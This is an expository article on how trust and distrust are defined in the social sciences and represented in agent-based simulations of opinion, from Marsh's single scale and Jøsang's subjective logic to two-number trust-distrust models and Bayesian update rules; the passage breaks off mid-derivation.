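# Distrust in models of multi-agent societies, and how trust is measured in economics, sociology and psychology

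## What trust and distrust mean, and why one word covers several things

Trust is an attitude that allows one person (the trustor) to depend on another (the trustee) who might let them down. Distrust is an expectation that the trustee will mislead or harm the trustor. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have measured trust for decades, using games with real money, survey questions and rating scales. Researchers who simulate societies on a computer instead give each simulated person a number for how much it distrusts each of the others, then observe whether the population comes to agree or splits into camps. Comparing the simulated numbers with the measured ones requires knowing what "trust" refers to in each case, which is often unclear.

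Suppose three people in an office say they do not trust their colleague Ruth with the annual budget. Nadia has seen Ruth's spreadsheets and thinks she is bad with figures. Peter thinks Ruth is good with figures but will use the budget to favour her own department. Irene started on Monday and has never met Ruth. All three might tick the same box on a questionnaire, and all would keep the budget away from Ruth. But a training course for Ruth could change Nadia's mind but not Peter's. Irene has no opinion to change yet, and after a month of working beside Ruth she might come to trust or distrust her.

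### What the word packs together

Nadia, Peter and Irene differ in what they believe about Ruth. People also use "trust" for things that are not beliefs at all.

| What "trust" can refer to | In the case of Ruth |
|---|---|
| A belief about competence | Ruth can draw up a budget without mistakes |
| A belief about intentions | Ruth will not bend the figures to suit herself |
| Willingness to be vulnerable | Being ready to give her the budget, although a failure would hurt |
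| An attitude to risk | Not minding much, in general, that things may go wrong |
| A feeling | Being at ease while she has the budget |
| The act of relying | Giving her the budget |

These usually go together, which is why one word can serve for all of them, but one can be present without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes "therapeutic trust", in which parents leave their teenagers the house or the car, believing that the teenagers may well abuse it but hoping that the gesture will make them more responsible. The parents perform the act of trust without holding the belief. Someone can also hold the belief without acting on it. A person who dislikes taking any chance with money may think highly of Ruth and still keep control of the budget. *Trust in Social Relations*, a review of the sociological research by Schilke, Reimann and Cook, accordingly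 treats risk and trust as separate things that affect each other. It cites a study of Airbnb users in which the more risk-averse users trusted less when the host had a high reputation.

The target of trust varies too. Trust in a particular person usually has limits. A patient who trusts her doctor to treat an illness would not trust the same doctor to fly an airliner. The political scientist Russell Hardin therefore described trust as a relation with three parts, in which A trusts B to do X. Generalised trust is trust in people one does not know, with no specific B or X. Trust can also attach to an institution. A saver may hand her money to a bank clerk without considering whether the clerk is honest, because she relies on banking regulation to protect her.

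### Definitions from three disciplines

According to *The experience of trust* (Barbalet, 2019), psychologists began studying trust between people in the 1950s and 1960s, management researchers in the 1970s, and sociologists in the 1980s. Researchers in each field defined trust to suit the problems they were studying.

Diego Gambetta (1988) gives a leading definition of trust in the rational-choice tradition, which treats people as weighing gains against losses. He defines trust as a subjective probability, the trustor's own estimate of how likely the trustee is to do a particular thing. This definition appeals to people who want to calculate with trust. The computer scientist Steve Marsh recalls looking for a form of trust that computers could use, settling on numbers, and finding support in Gambetta's definition, though he doubts that trust really is a probability.

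The philosopher Karen Jones calls theories that treat trust as a probability estimate "risk-assessment views". Critics object that these theories don't distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it fails, but, as Annette Baier pointed out, only trust can be betrayed. A more practical problem is that a probability doesn't account for the stakes. A manager who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Ruth will do well might trust her with the stationery budget but not the payroll.

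The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that modern life presents people with more possible outcomes than they can check, and that trust reduces this complexity to something they can act on. He also separated trust from confidence. Allegra Lab's *Trust*, an essay on the idea's history, explains that people need trust when they see alternatives and take a risk, but only confidence when they rely on the ordinary background they take for granted. Luhmann's account explains why societies need trust, but it is much less help in determining how much trust a particular person has or what that trust consists of, since a belief, a habit or a feeling could each make the world simpler.

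Psychologists and management researchers mostly follow Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In their model, beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity and a general propensity to trust people lead to trust, which in turn leads to taking risks. Denise Rousseau and colleagues (1998) kept the willingness to be vulnerable and based it on positive expectations about the other's intentions or behaviour. Sociologists now use this definition too. Schilke and colleagues adopt it and think a consensus is forming around it.

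The definition is simple because it leaves so much out. Nadia, Peter and Irene are all unwilling to be vulnerable to Ruth, so they would score the same on a measure of willingness alone. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure their beliefs separately.

### Why distrust is more than missing trust

An older definition merges them more fully. The psychologist Morton Deutsch (1962), quoted in eCampusOntario's textbook on trust, imagined a person facing a path that could turn out well or badly, depending on another person's behaviour. The harm if it went badly would be greater than the benefit if it went well. Deutsch called taking the path a trusting choice and declining it a distrustful one. By this definition Irene distrusts Ruth, even though she has nothing against her.

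Most philosophers who have considered the matter think distrust is more than the absence of trust. *Trust and Distrust* (D'Cruz, 2020) follows Trudy Govier in calling the two attitudes contraries rather than contradictories. Exactly one of two contradictories must hold, as a whole number must be either odd or even. Contraries cannot both hold, but both may fail, since a wall can be neither white nor black. In the same way, Irene neither trusts nor distrusts Ruth. Katherine Hawley gives an example in which evidence is not the issue. She does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be rude to conclude that she distrusts them.

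Hawley argues that trust and distrust make sense only where somebody has a commitment. To distrust someone to do something is to believe she is committed to doing it but not rely on her to do it. This handles the champagne example well. D'Cruz offers a harder case, a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He believes the borrowers are committed to repaying and does not rely on them to repay, so Hawley's conditions hold. But he hopes they will default, and it would be odd to say that he distrusts them. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be a defensive stance towards someone seen as a threat. That seems right for the cases that matter here, and it fits the idea that distrust is an expectation of being misled or harmed.

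Paul Faulkner disagrees that there is a middle state between trust and distrust. He argues that if trust is a background attitude to a person, rather than a judgement about a task, losing it leaves distrust. D'Cruz replies that this applies only to lost trust, and so not to people like Irene. He adds that even lost trust need not become distrust. Someone may learn that a reliable friend had no choice but to be reliable, and conclude only that the friend's record is no evidence of whether the friend can be trusted.

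It is less clear whether Nadia distrusts Ruth. D'Cruz says that doubts about competence can be grounds for distrust, and Hawley notes that one can distrust someone for being careless without suspecting ill will. But D'Cruz also observes that doubts about competence differ from doubts about goodwill. A householder may distrust someone with the wiring but not the plumbing, although this doubt tends to spread if the person seems not to know his own limits. Doubt about a person's goodwill covers many kinds of dealings from the start, and it leads to resentment rather than the wariness that comes with doubt about skill. If distrust means expecting to be deliberately misled or harmed, only Peter has it.

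Researchers who build models have their own terms for the states between trust and distrust. *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics* (2026) takes four terms from Marsh and Mark Dibben: trust, distrust, mistrust (a change in the relationship, for instance after a betrayal) and "untrust". Untrust means having some trust in a person, but not enough to rely on them, and not expecting harm from them. The paper's model divides untrust into a kind that comes from ignorance and a kind in which trust and distrust are both fairly high. Philosophers who hold that nobody can both trust and distrust a person about the same matter would object to the second kind, but *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) reports that some psychologists accept it.

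### Six concepts or one

*The Meanings of Trust* (McKnight and Chervany, 1996) surveys the meanings of "trust" in research literature and dictionaries. The word had 24 numbered definitions in the Random House dictionary, 9 in Webster's and 18 in the Oxford. "Confidence" had 8, 6 and 13, and "cooperation" had 6, 3 and 2. Only words like "love", with 24, 17 and 28, had as many or more. These counts are suggestive at most, because they depend on how finely an editor divides a word's meanings, and some of the Webster's definitions concern financial trusts rather than trusting someone.

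McKnight and Chervany's survey of sixty research articles and books is better evidence. They sorted the works by how each defined trust, and a work could fall into more than one category. Belief came up 27 times, expectation 23, behaviour 20, feeling 19 and intention 9. A few works defined trust as a feature of social structures or of the trustor's personality. Thirty-six of the sixty used more than one category. McKnight and Chervany picked works that others cited or that took a unique view, and left out many that borrowed a definition, so the figures show how wide the range of meanings is but not how common each meaning is among researchers.

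McKnight and Chervany use the term "homonymy" for one label covering more than one construct. The word "trust" covers beliefs, feelings, actions and willingness to take risks, so measures that share the name need not measure the same thing. Measured "trust" may fall in one study because people thought worse of each other, and in another because they had become more careful with money.

McKnight and Chervany proposed to keep several concepts and fix the meaning of each. Three of their six form a chain:

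- Trusting beliefs are beliefs that the other person is benevolent, honest, competent and predictable in the situation, along with confidence in those beliefs.
- Trusting intention is a willingness to depend on the person, with a feeling of relative security, even though things may go badly.
- Trusting behaviour is actually depending on the person.

Beliefs lead to intention, and intention leads to behaviour. The other three concepts influence this sequence but are not part of it. System trust is a belief that rules, contracts and guarantees are in place. Dispositional trust is a general tendency to trust people. A situational decision to trust is a policy of trusting anyone in a certain kind of situation because the likely gain is worth the risk.

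This scheme separates Nadia from Peter, since competence and benevolence are different beliefs. It also excludes some arrangements, such as a supervisor watching an employee through a video camera. McKnight and Chervany count that as control, not trust, because the supervisor is depending on the camera. But a researcher who wants to cover the whole scheme has to measure six things, and the links between them were still mostly untested when McKnight and Chervany proposed them.

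In *What is Trust?* (2016), the sociologist Blaine Robbins instead recommends that researchers give up varieties of trust and agree on a single concept with four essential properties: the beliefs of an actor A, the trustworthiness of an actor B, the matter at hand, and an outcome that is not yet known. He defines trust as A's belief that B is capable of and committed to doing a particular thing. This definition excludes willingness and action. It also excludes trust in people in general, because that specifies neither a B nor a matter.

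Robbins's *When Social Constraints Increase Trust* (2016) applies the definition. Participants read about an imaginary car mechanic and rated how far they trusted the mechanic to provide "justifiable and quality auto repairs". The eleven-point scale ran from complete distrust, through "neither trust nor distrust", to complete trust. The question specifies who is to do what, but each answer still combines beliefs about the mechanic's competence and honesty, and doubt about either lowers the score. Nadia and Peter could therefore give Ruth the same low score for different reasons. Irene would presumably choose the midpoint, or the "don't know" option that Robbins also provided.

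A single belief-based concept therefore removes much, but not all, of the portmanteau problem. It makes studies easier to compare by keeping feelings, risk-taking and actions out of the measure. However, it does not separate doubts about skill from doubts about motive, the distinction one would most want when studying distrust. Philosophers face a similar choice. Some have become pluralists who accept several forms of trust, but most are still looking for one account that unifies them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

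### Why a simulation needs one meaning

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many simple decision-makers, the agents, interact by fixed rules while a researcher observes the overall result. In a model of opinion, a few hundred agents might start with random views. At each step one agent, the speaker, states an opinion, and another, the listener, adjusts its own opinion according to how much it trusts the speaker. Whether the group agrees or splits depends on these interactions and is not programmed in. The researcher can change one rule and rerun the model to see whether the outcome changes, which is hardly possible with a real society.

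Survey respondents can leave "trust" vague, but a programmer has to be precise because the program must do something definite with whatever the agent has stored. Modellers have made very different choices. *Socio-inspired ICT* (2013), a report on agent-based systems, sets aside most of the social, psychological and biological sides of trust to concentrate on a formalism. *Trust from Ethical Point of View* (2024) instead builds "emotional agents", whose feelings follow the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions and influence their decisions. Other models use trust to decide whether one agent should delegate a task to another or several should cooperate. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) found no universally accepted trust model that suited the range of agent designs then in use.

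The choice of meaning affects what the agents do. Suppose Ruth answers a yes-or-no question. If she is so incompetent that her answers are no better than coin tosses, a sensible listener ignores her and keeps its opinion. If she lies nine times out of ten, her "yes" is good evidence for "no", and the listener should move away from what she says. If the listener has never met her, it might keep its opinion for now and start recording how often she is right. A low "trust" value could represent any of these situations, and each requires different code.

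## How a model stores distrust: one number, two numbers or a probability

The simplest way to model distrust is for one agent to store a single number about another. Peter thinks Ruth would manipulate the budget, so he stores a low trust value for her. Irene has never met Ruth, but the program still needs a value for her to store. Whether it should be zero depends on the scale. On some scales zero means a stranger, and on others it means a person who is certain to let you down. If the number is the chance that a speaker reverses the truth, zero means complete trust.

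### One scale from distrust to trust

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, put trust and distrust on one scale that runs from −1, complete distrust, to just below +1. He left out +1 because it would mean blind trust, and he held that trusting someone involves thinking about them. He kept −1 because people usually reach complete distrust by considering what someone has done.

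Marsh's agents have three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's general disposition, built up from all its experience. General trust is its trust in a particular agent. Situational trust is its trust in that agent for a particular task. The agent works out the third kind from the second:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

Utility, from −1 to +1, is what the agent stands to gain. Importance, from 0 to 1, is how much the task matters to it at the time. The estimate of general trust summarises earlier dealings in similar situations. An optimist takes the highest past value, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the average. The agent then cooperates if situational trust reaches a threshold:

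cooperation threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + estimated general trust)

Suppose a manager is deciding whether to give Ruth the budget. The utility is 0.8, the importance is 0.5 and the manager's general trust is 0.6, so situational trust is 0.24. If the risk is 0.3 and Ruth's competence is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.12, and the manager hands over the budget because situational trust is higher. If general trust were only 0.1, situational trust would be 0.04 and the threshold about 0.19, so the manager would keep the budget.

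Marsh himself pointed out that his formulas work badly with negative values. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so an agent that distrusts another and expects to lose from the task can end up with high situational trust. Marsh called this behaviour Machiavellian. The threshold formula has a worse fault, because it can make an agent cooperate with someone it strongly distrusts. For example, with a general trust of −0.8, a competence of 0.3, and a risk and importance of 1, the threshold is −2. If the utility is 0.5, situational trust is −0.4, which is above the threshold, so the agent cooperates. Marsh called such thresholds nonsensical and suggested taking trust out of that formula again. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out unless it also changes the perceived risk.

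A modeller can repair the arithmetic, but the meaning of the stored number is harder to settle. Marsh said that his values represent subjective probabilities of trustworthy behaviour, but probabilities can't be negative, so the lower half of the scale must mean something else. He also said that an agent might store a zero because it doesn't know the other agent, has only just met it, is impartial, or once trusted it and lowered the value after seeing it behave badly. A zero therefore doesn't distinguish a stranger from an agent that has lost the other's trust.

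Eleven years later, Marsh and Mark Dibben named the regions of the scale in a keynote paper in *Trust Management* (Herrmann, Issarny and Shiu, 2005). Situational trust is called distrust below zero, untrust between zero and the cooperation threshold, and trust at or above the threshold. The manager's situational trust of 0.04 is below the threshold of 0.19, so it counts as untrust, though the manager might still go ahead with a contract or some checks in place. Since the threshold depends on the task, the same general trust in Ruth can count as trust for the stationery and untrust for the payroll. This partly answers the complaint that a bare probability leaves out the stakes. Marsh and Dibben asked in passing what a trust value of zero is, but left the question open.

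Mistrust has no region of its own. Marsh and Dibben modelled the word on "misinformation", which may be innocently false, whereas "disinformation" is deliberate. They use it to mean trust that the trustor later discovers was misplaced. *Can We See It?*, a chapter of Marsh's later textbook, widens the term to include mistaken distrust, as when someone takes an instant dislike to an honest colleague and never gives him a chance. A program cannot identify mistrust from the stored number alone, so it has to compare the decision with how the trustee actually behaves.

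In the same chapter Marsh says he thinks distrust is different from low trust, but he kept a single scale because people move from trust to distrust, and sometimes back, so the two must be connected. He now takes zero to mean not having enough information to judge either way. This is a sensible convention for Irene, but it leaves no number for someone who has plenty of conflicting information.

In *Distrust*, Cofta criticizes builders of multi-agent systems for often treating distrust as negative trust without justification. He distinguishes distrust from ignorance because an ignorant agent must rely on a default it cannot justify. Yet he uses negative trust in his own model, where it lowers an agent's confidence and reverses evidence from distrusted sources. A model can therefore reasonably represent an expectation of harm as a negative number, as long as it stores ignorance separately.

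### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A plain probability, from 0 to 1, has the same ambiguity at 0.5 instead of at zero, which now means that the trustee is certain to fail. An agent might store 0.5 because it has seen Ruth succeed fifty times in a hundred, or because it has never seen her do anything.

Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, separates these cases by storing what he calls an opinion. An opinion about a statement, such as "Ruth will do the budget honestly", contains three amounts:

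belief + disbelief + uncertainty = 1

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. Irene's opinion of Ruth is (0, 0, 1), so her zero belief no longer suggests that she thinks badly of Ruth. Peter's might be (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The method builds on Dempster-Shafer theory, a theory of evidence in which an observer can put belief on a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, someone who knows only that one of two clerks made an error can put all her belief on the pair, which makes her uncertainty about each clerk 1.

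An agent that has to act may still need a single probability. For this Jøsang adds a fourth number, which he calls relative atomicity in the paper and the base rate in later work. It determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favour of the statement:

expected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

With four equally likely possibilities and no evidence, the base rate of each is one quarter. In Jøsang's worked example, belief is 0.40, disbelief 0.10, uncertainty 0.50 and the base rate 0.60, so the expected probability is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. An opinion with belief 0.70, disbelief 0.30 and no uncertainty gives the same expected probability. Infinitely many opinions share each expected probability, so a model that stores only the probability does not record how much the agent knows. The base rate can also strongly affect the expected probability when there is little evidence.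 In the tutorial *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2016) gives an opinion with a belief of 0.4 but an expected probability of 0.76, because the base rate is 0.9. In a simulated society, the base rate would be a natural way to represent an agent's trust in people it does not know.

*Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems* (Wang and Singh, 2007) uses Jøsang's three amounts to define three attitudes. Trust is high belief with little disbelief or uncertainty, distrust is high disbelief with little belief or uncertainty, and lack of trust is high uncertainty. But Wang and Singh object to how Jøsang and colleagues calculate certainty (1 minus uncertainty) from experience, because they think mixed evidence should leave an agent less sure. Under Jøsang and colleagues' formula, certainty after n experiences, good or bad, is n ÷ (n + 1), so four good experiences give the same certainty, 0.80, as two good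 and two bad ones.

Their alternative starts from an agent that considers every possible chance of good behaviour equally likely, which makes a flat curve. Each experience bends the curve. If f(p) is the height of the curve at chance p, certainty measures how far the curve has moved from flat:

certainty = ½ ∫ |f(p) − 1| dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1

Certainty is now 0.54 after four good experiences, 0.35 after three good and one bad, and 0.29 after two of each. It still rises with more evidence of a similar balance, to 0.46 after six good experiences out of eight and 0.70 after 69 out of 98.

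This is better statistics, but it barely distinguishes mixed experience from little experience. By the same formula, an agent that has had one good experience with Ruth has a certainty of 0.25, while one that has had two good and two bad has a certainty of 0.29. Under the older rule, two good and two bad experiences give (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is plainly different from knowing nothing. A modeller who wants to tell the two cases apart is better served by the older rule, or by storing the counts of good and bad experiences.

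Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, trace probabilistic and subjective-logic models to the 2000s and describe a shift since then towards machine learning on large datasets. The two older approaches are still separate categories among the ten they review. They note that probabilistic models work well with sparse or noisy interactions but need a starting distribution and can be slow to compute.

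### Trust and distrust as separate numbers

In Jøsang's scheme belief and disbelief share a total of 1, so they cannot both be high. Ohkubo, Oda and colleagues (2018), in *Trust representation under confusion and ignorance*, argue that a single scale has no proper value for an agent that is both trusted and distrusted. Kawabe, Koizumi and colleagues (2019), in *On Trust Confusional, Trust Ignorant, and Trust Transitions*, therefore store a degree of trust t and a degree of distrust d, each free to take any value from 0 to 1. Two further quantities follow from them:

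net trust T = t − d

contradiction U = t + d − 1

Net trust serves the same purpose as Marsh's single number. Contradiction is positive when trust and distrust are both fairly high and negative when both are low.

| Relationship | t | d | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| What a single scale assumes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nearly unknown | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
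| Complete conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A model with one scale stores 0.2 for each of the first three relationships and 0 for the last two, so it cannot distinguish the conflicted relationship from the nearly unknown one. Zero net trust means only that trust and distrust are equal. U is needed to show whether both are high or low.

If t is belief and d is disbelief, Jøsang's uncertainty equals −U. The nearly unknown relationship in the table has an uncertainty of 0.6, but the conflicted one would need an uncertainty of −0.4, which his scheme does not allow. In a second comparison, Kawabe, Koizumi and colleagues (2019) also conclude that both methods can express indifference to an unknown person, but only theirs can express trusting someone while secretly distrusting them.

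A model that allows a t of 0.8 alongside a d of 0.6 is harder to interpret, because it is not obvious what the two numbers are about. Jøsang's opinion concerns one statement, which is either true or false, so it makes sense that strong belief leaves little room for disbelief. Someone who admires Ruth's skill and suspects her motives holds two compatible beliefs about two statements. A model could store these as two opinions, which would keep the doubt about motive separate from the view of skill. A pair (t, d) records that something is wrong but not what. Kawabe and colleagues' example has a similar difficulty. They describe a message that agrees with other messages but comes from an unknown sender, so that it is both trustworthy and not trustworthy. An unknown sender is a reason to have little trust, but hardly a reason to expect harm.

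The boundaries between the categories also need care. An agent with t = 0.1 and d = 0.2 hardly knows the other agent, but its net trust is −0.1, and any net trust below zero counts as distrust. Both kinds of untrust, confused and ignorant, require net trust above zero, so the complete stranger in the table belongs to neither.

### What the second number does in a simulated society

Mozhgan Khanjanianpak and Yu-Ru Lin built these two quantities into a model of opinion in *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics*. Each agent has a belief about some statement, which starts at a random value between −5 and +5. Each also has a fixed set of neighbours, and a fixed t and d for every one of them. A neighbour has influence only if it meets two conditions: net trust must be above a trust threshold, and contradiction must be below a contradiction threshold. The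 agent's belief then moves towards the beliefs of its influential neighbours:

rate of change of an agent's belief = sum of (neighbour's belief − own belief) over all influential neighbours

If an agent at −1 has one influential neighbour at +3, the difference is 4, so the agent's belief rises by 0.004 in the first time step of 0.001. For a given difference of belief, all influential neighbours have the same effect, however far above the threshold they are. Neighbours that fail a condition have no effect. Distrust in this model can make a listener ignore a speaker, but it never makes the listener move away from what the speaker says, which would be a sensible response to a known liar.

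Khanjanianpak and Lin first drew t and d independently, each evenly spread between 0 and 1. They then made distrust depend on trust:

d = 0.5 + ρ × (t − 0.5) + noise

Here ρ lies between −1 and 0, and the noise is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.15. If d falls outside 0 to 1, the program redraws the noise. With ρ = −0.4 and no noise, distrust of a fully trusted neighbour (t = 1) is 0.3, and distrust of a wholly untrusted one (t = 0) is 0.7.

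Khanjanianpak and Lin call ρ a correlation parameter, but it is a slope. With ρ = −0.4 and the smaller noise, the correlation between trust and distrust is about −0.9. The formula also gives distrust a narrower range than the independent draws do, so the two cases differ in the spread of distrust as well as in its correlation with trust.

The simulations used three kinds of network, with 1,000 agents in the main runs. In a complete network, every agent is a neighbour of every other agent. In an Erdős–Rényi network, links are random and agents have about 100 neighbours each. A Barabási–Albert network has the same average number of neighbours but includes hubs, which are agents with far more neighbours than most. The outcome recorded for each pair of thresholds was whether the population reached a single belief (consensus) or stayed divided (fragmentation).

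With independent values on the complete network, most pairs of thresholds led to consensus. Agents did not reach consensus when they required net trust above about 0.87, however much contradiction they tolerated. Close to this boundary, they formed local groups whose members agreed with each other. With stricter thresholds, no agent had a neighbour that influenced it, so beliefs never changed. The population was then fragmented but not polarised, because no camps had formed.

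Making trust and distrust negatively correlated reduced the range of thresholds that produced consensus. Take a trust threshold of 0.1 and a contradiction threshold of 0. With independent values about 20 per cent of neighbours meet both conditions. With ρ = −0.4 and no noise, none do, because contradiction and net trust now rise together:

U = T × (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

Any neighbour with positive net trust therefore has positive contradiction too. Raising the contradiction threshold to 0.2 lets about 26 per cent through.

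Khanjanianpak and Lin report that the consensus region shrinks as the correlation grows stronger, but in their noise-free formula the effect depends on the agents' trust threshold. For agents with a threshold of 0.5, moving ρ from −0.4 to −1 lowers the contradiction they must tolerate from 0.21 to 0, which makes influence easier. For agents with a threshold of −0.5, the same change raises it from −0.21 to 0, which makes influence harder. Over all pairs of thresholds, the share that permits any influence rises slightly, from about 45 to 50 per cent. If trust and distrust were independent, the share in a very large complete network would be about 88 per cent. The large loss therefore comes from correlating distrust with trust at all, while strengthening the correlation mostly changes which pairs of thresholds permit influence.

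More noise widened the consensus region again, because it scattered some neighbours into the permitted range. Having fewer neighbours narrowed it. Hubs made little difference to the boundary, and larger networks of 5,000 agents with about 50 neighbours each gave similar patterns. Khanjanianpak and Lin summarise these effects with a comfort index, which multiplies an agent's number of neighbours by the fraction expected to meet both conditions. An agent with 100 neighbours and a fraction of 0.26 can expect 26 influential neighbours. An average of one influential neighbour per agent roughly marks where influence becomes possible, but it doesn't guarantee consensus, which also depends on how the influential links connect.

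### Should a near-stranger count for more than a conflicted colleague?

The same two thresholds, net trust above 0.1 and contradiction below 0, separate the two relationships that have the same score on a single scale. Both have a net trust of 0.2 and meet the first condition. The nearly unknown neighbour (0.3, 0.1) also meets the second, with a contradiction of −0.6, and gets full influence. The conflicted neighbour (0.8, 0.6) gets no influence because its contradiction is 0.4.

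This is plausible in some situations. A shopper may ignore a knowledgeable salesman who earns commission and listen to a passer-by with no stake in the sale. But the rule also excludes a close colleague with a trust of 0.9 and a distrust of 0.2, because their contradiction is 0.1, even though their net trust is 0.7. Even someone who is completely trusted and not distrusted at all has a contradiction of 0 and narrowly fails. Few people would take a near-stranger's word on an important matter but disregard a colleague about whom they had one small reservation.

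The mistake is to treat low contradiction as always good. Khanjanianpak and Lin call U the "uncertainty degree", but a complete stranger has the lowest possible U, whereas in Jøsang's scheme the same stranger has the highest possible uncertainty. Raising the upper limit on U would readmit the colleague, but no upper limit alone can exclude the stranger. A modeller could add a lower limit, say U above −0.5, so that an agent must know a neighbour reasonably well before following it.

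One of Khanjanianpak and Lin's experiments shows how much this can matter. They gave hubs initial beliefs near +5, so the other agents leaned towards negative beliefs, and they made agents trust their better-connected neighbours more. With a trust threshold of 0.2 and a contradiction threshold of 0.8, the population settled on a positive belief, as one would expect when people follow those they trust. With thresholds of −0.8 and 0, it settled on a negative one, even when they increased the number of such hubs. The low contradiction threshold excluded many of the trusted hubs, and the low trust threshold admitted neighbours whom the agents distrusted on balance. By the noise-free formula, with ρ above −1, every neighbour with negative contradiction also has negative net trust, so the agents followed the neighbours they trusted least.

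Khanjanianpak and Lin generated the trust and distrust values behind all of these results rather than measuring them in real relationships. They acknowledge that the match between the comfort index and the simulations is not independent confirmation, since both use the same generated values, and they suggest testing it with empirical ones. Such data would also show whether any relationships fall in the conflicted region, where one person both trusts and distrusts another.

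## How an agent learns whom to distrust

Khanjanianpak and Lin's agents kept the same trust and distrust values throughout a run. People revise their view of each other with experience, so a modeller who wants agents to do the same needs a rule for updating these values. The simplest rule is to count promises.

### Counting kept and broken promises

Suppose Ruth has made Irene eight promises, keeping seven and breaking one. Dividing seven by eight gives a reliability of 0.875. But this method gives a perfect score to someone who has kept a single promise, and no score at all to a stranger. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, use a formula that avoids both problems:

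expected reliability = (kept + 1) ÷ (kept + broken + 2)

Ruth now scores 0.8, someone who has kept one promise out of one scores 0.67, and a stranger scores 0.5. The formula works as if everybody started with one kept promise and one broken one, and these matter less as real evidence builds up.

The score is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each reliability between 0 and 1 is. In *Trust beyond reputation* (2011), the curve starts flat, as Beta(1, 1), and becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) after s successes in n trials. Ruth kept seven of eight promises, so her curve is Beta(8, 2), which averages 0.8. Someone who has kept three promises and broken none has the same average but a wider curve, because three promises are less evidence than eight. Wang and Singh's measure of certainty uses the same kind of curve.

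People change, so old promises may be a poor guide. Jøsang and Ismail give recent behaviour more weight by multiplying the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 whenever new evidence arrives. With a factor of 0.8, Ruth scores 0.68 if the broken promise was her latest and 0.80 if it was her first. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) applies the same formula to networks of machines.

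Jøsang and Ismail also let more valuable transactions add more to the counts. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had gained good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales first. Weighting by value makes it harder to build a reputation on small sales and then use it for one large fraud.

All of this assumes that Irene eventually finds out whether Ruth kept her word. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, call this outcome-based estimation. It suits a pregnancy test, whose results people can later compare with the facts, but not a simulated society whose agents argue about politics and never learn the right answer. The alternative is to judge a speaker by what one already believes. In Merdes and colleagues' example, Anna thinks vaccines do not cause autism and sees an acquaintance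 claim that they do. A rule for such cases has to lower her trust in the acquaintance and also make her slightly less sure of her own view.

### Treating an opinion as a noisy report

Alves and Caticha derived a rule of this kind in *Frustration, glassy behavior and dynamical annealing in societies of Neural Networks* (2021). Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues used it again in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Their agents give yes-or-no opinions on issues. Each issue is a list of numbers, and each agent has a list of weights showing how much each number matters to it. The agent multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no otherwise.

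For example, a proposal to close a high street to cars might score 0.6 for cleaner air and 0.8 for lost trade. An agent that gives these weights of 1 and −0.5 gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a weak yes.

When a speaker states an opinion, the listener assumes that the question has a right answer and that the speaker passes it on through a noisy channel, which reverses it with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, the speaker is right nine times in ten. The listener does not know ε, and its estimate of ε is its distrust of the speaker.

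The listener stores its distrust as a number μ, which can take any value, and converts it into a probability:

ε = Φ(μ)

Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of μ. A μ of −1 means a 16 per cent chance of reversal, 0 means 50 per cent and +1 means 84 per cent, so negative values represent trust and positive values represent distrust. Alves and Caticha considered a Beta distribution for ε, but it caused technical difficulties. With Φ, they could represent the listener's uncertainty about μ by a bell curve.

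The agent therefore stores two numbers about each speaker, its best estimate μ and a variance V for how unsure it is of that estimate. Averaging the chance of reversal over this uncertainty gives Φ(h_μ), where h_μ is the distrust field:

h_μ = μ ÷ √(1 + V)

With μ at −1, the chance of reversal is 17 per cent if V is 0.1 and 34 per cent if V is 5, because the estimate is closer to one half when the agent knows less about the speaker.

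The agreement field, h_w, does the same for the listener's own opinion. If S is the variance of the listener's total, then:

h_w = (listener's total × speaker's opinion) ÷ √(1 + S)

The speaker's opinion is +1 for yes and −1 for no, so h_w is positive when the speaker and listener agree and negative when they disagree. Its size shows how sure the listener is. Φ(h_w) is the probability the listener assigns, before hearing the speaker, to the speaker's stated opinion being right. The 1 under the root allows for slight differences in how the speaker and listener understand the question.

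The listener can hear a given opinion in two ways. Either the opinion is right and the channel left it alone, or it is wrong and the channel reversed the right answer. Adding the two probabilities gives the evidence, Z:

Z = Φ(h_w) × (1 − Φ(h_μ)) + (1 − Φ(h_w)) × Φ(h_μ)

Z is the probability the listener had assigned to what it heard. A low Z means the listener was surprised, which happens when it disagrees with someone it trusts or agrees with someone it distrusts.

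Bayes' rule then says how to revise both beliefs. The exact answer is no longer a bell curve, so Alves and Caticha replace it with the bell curve that has the same average and spread. Each belief then moves in the direction that would have made the message less surprising, by an amount that depends on an update factor:

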